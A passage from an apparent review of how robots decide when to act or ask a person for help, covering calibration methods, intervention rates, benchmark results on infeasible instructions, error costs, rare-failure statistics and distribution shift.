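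KnowNo assumes that the robot can carry out whatever action it selects, but in the kitchen test on a real robot, the plan was right 87% of the time and the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) therefore has the robot predict the results of ten possible movements and add the option "none of the above". If one movement remains after calibration, the robot acts, and if several options remain, it asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to guide the arm.

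They measured the share of steps in which a person intervened:

| Who decides when a person steps in | Placing a cup | Inserting a block |
|---|---|---|
| The robot, using the new method | 6% | 5% |
| A person who watches throughout | 10% | 6% |
| The robot, when several versions of its control software disagree | 16% | 26% |

A spoken question counts as one step of intervention in these figures, however long the person takes to think about it. Yuan and colleagues also sort the robot's choices into right actions, wrong actions, necessary requests and unnecessary requests. Coverage and selective risk don't separate necessary requests from unnecessary ones, so neither would show whether Drone Y could have got 19 of its 20 referred decisions right by itself.

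Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested whether a robot's requests come at the right moments. Their software learns to estimate how far the robot's next movement will be from an expert's, and asks for help when the estimate is too high. They tried it in simulation with three robot control models:

| Control model | Success without help | Success with help | Decision points with help |
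|---|---|---|---|
| MiniVLA | 51.8% | 62.8% | 20.8% |
| OpenVLA | 57.4% | 68.6% | 33.3% |
| π0-FAST | 62.8% | 72.0% | 49.0% |

When π0-FAST got the same amount of help at random moments, its success rate rose only to 65.5%. Good timing therefore accounts for 6.5 of the 9.2 points it gained. The method reached the user's target in 11 of 12 settings, though some targets were modest. On the longest tasks, π0-FAST met a target of 40% with help at two thirds of its decision points. The "expert" was another trained control program, so the experiment does not show how well people would have helped.

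Without such methods, current robot planners rarely hold back. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models with photographs and 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as given, such as fetching a rubber duck that is not there or putting a keyboard inside a cup. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, held back on 39.0% of them, while a version of Gemini made for robots did so on 16.5%. Better prompts raised the robot version's figure to 93.6%. But a robot that refused every instruction would score 100% on this set, so a high score is useful only if the robot still carries out ordinary instructions.

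### Deciding what counts as an error

An error count depends on how an error is defined. In the food-sorting experiment, Ren and colleagues simulated a person who likes eggs and fruit and dislikes doughnuts, and the robot's choices were right or wrong only by those tastes. Liu and colleagues train their software on the distance between the robot's movement and an expert's, but as Yuan and colleagues point out, there are several good ways to grasp a cup. A robot that grasps it differently from the expert may ask for help it does not need.

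Selective risk also counts every error equally. Suppose drone X's eight errors were blurred photographs that cost 1.5 each to retake, and drone Y's one error was a collision that cost 500. X then costs 12 + 5 = 17 and Y costs 500 + 20 = 520, although Y's selective risk is much lower. An evaluator can report serious errors separately, but these are usually the rarest and so the hardest to measure.

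### Rare failures and changed conditions

Small samples give little information about rare failures. A drone that fails on 14% of its missions still has about a 5% chance of completing 20 in a row, so the 20 successes reported by Fang and colleagues do not rule out a failure rate that high. Similarly, Drone Y's one error in 80 is compatible with a true selective risk of nearly 6%.

Safety engineers often need much lower rates. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) uses a limit of one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a robot meets this limit would take about three million hours, or 340 years, of operation without a dangerous failure. The calibration sets used by Yuan and colleagues (80 examples) and Ren and colleagues (400) are far too small to show such a low rate.

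The guarantees also hold only on average. Suppose a drone completes 92% of its missions in clear air and 22% in fog, and one mission in ten is foggy. Its overall rate is 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 22% = 85%, so it meets an 85% target even though it fails most of its foggy missions. If half of its missions are later foggy, the rate drops to 57% with the same software and threshold.

Conformal prediction does not protect against such a change, because it assumes that new situations resemble the calibration examples. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this assumption is less plausible when a machine makes a sequence of decisions. The machine's own improvement can also break the assumption. Liu and colleagues' robot changes its behaviour as it stores and reuses the expert's corrections, so they have to recalibrate it with new examples after every update.

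Some methods recalibrate while the robot works. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) describes adaptive versions of conformal prediction that maintain their guarantees as conditions shift. A drone using such a method would ask its operator more often after a run of errors in fog. But it would have to make some errors and find out which decisions had been wrong before it became more careful.
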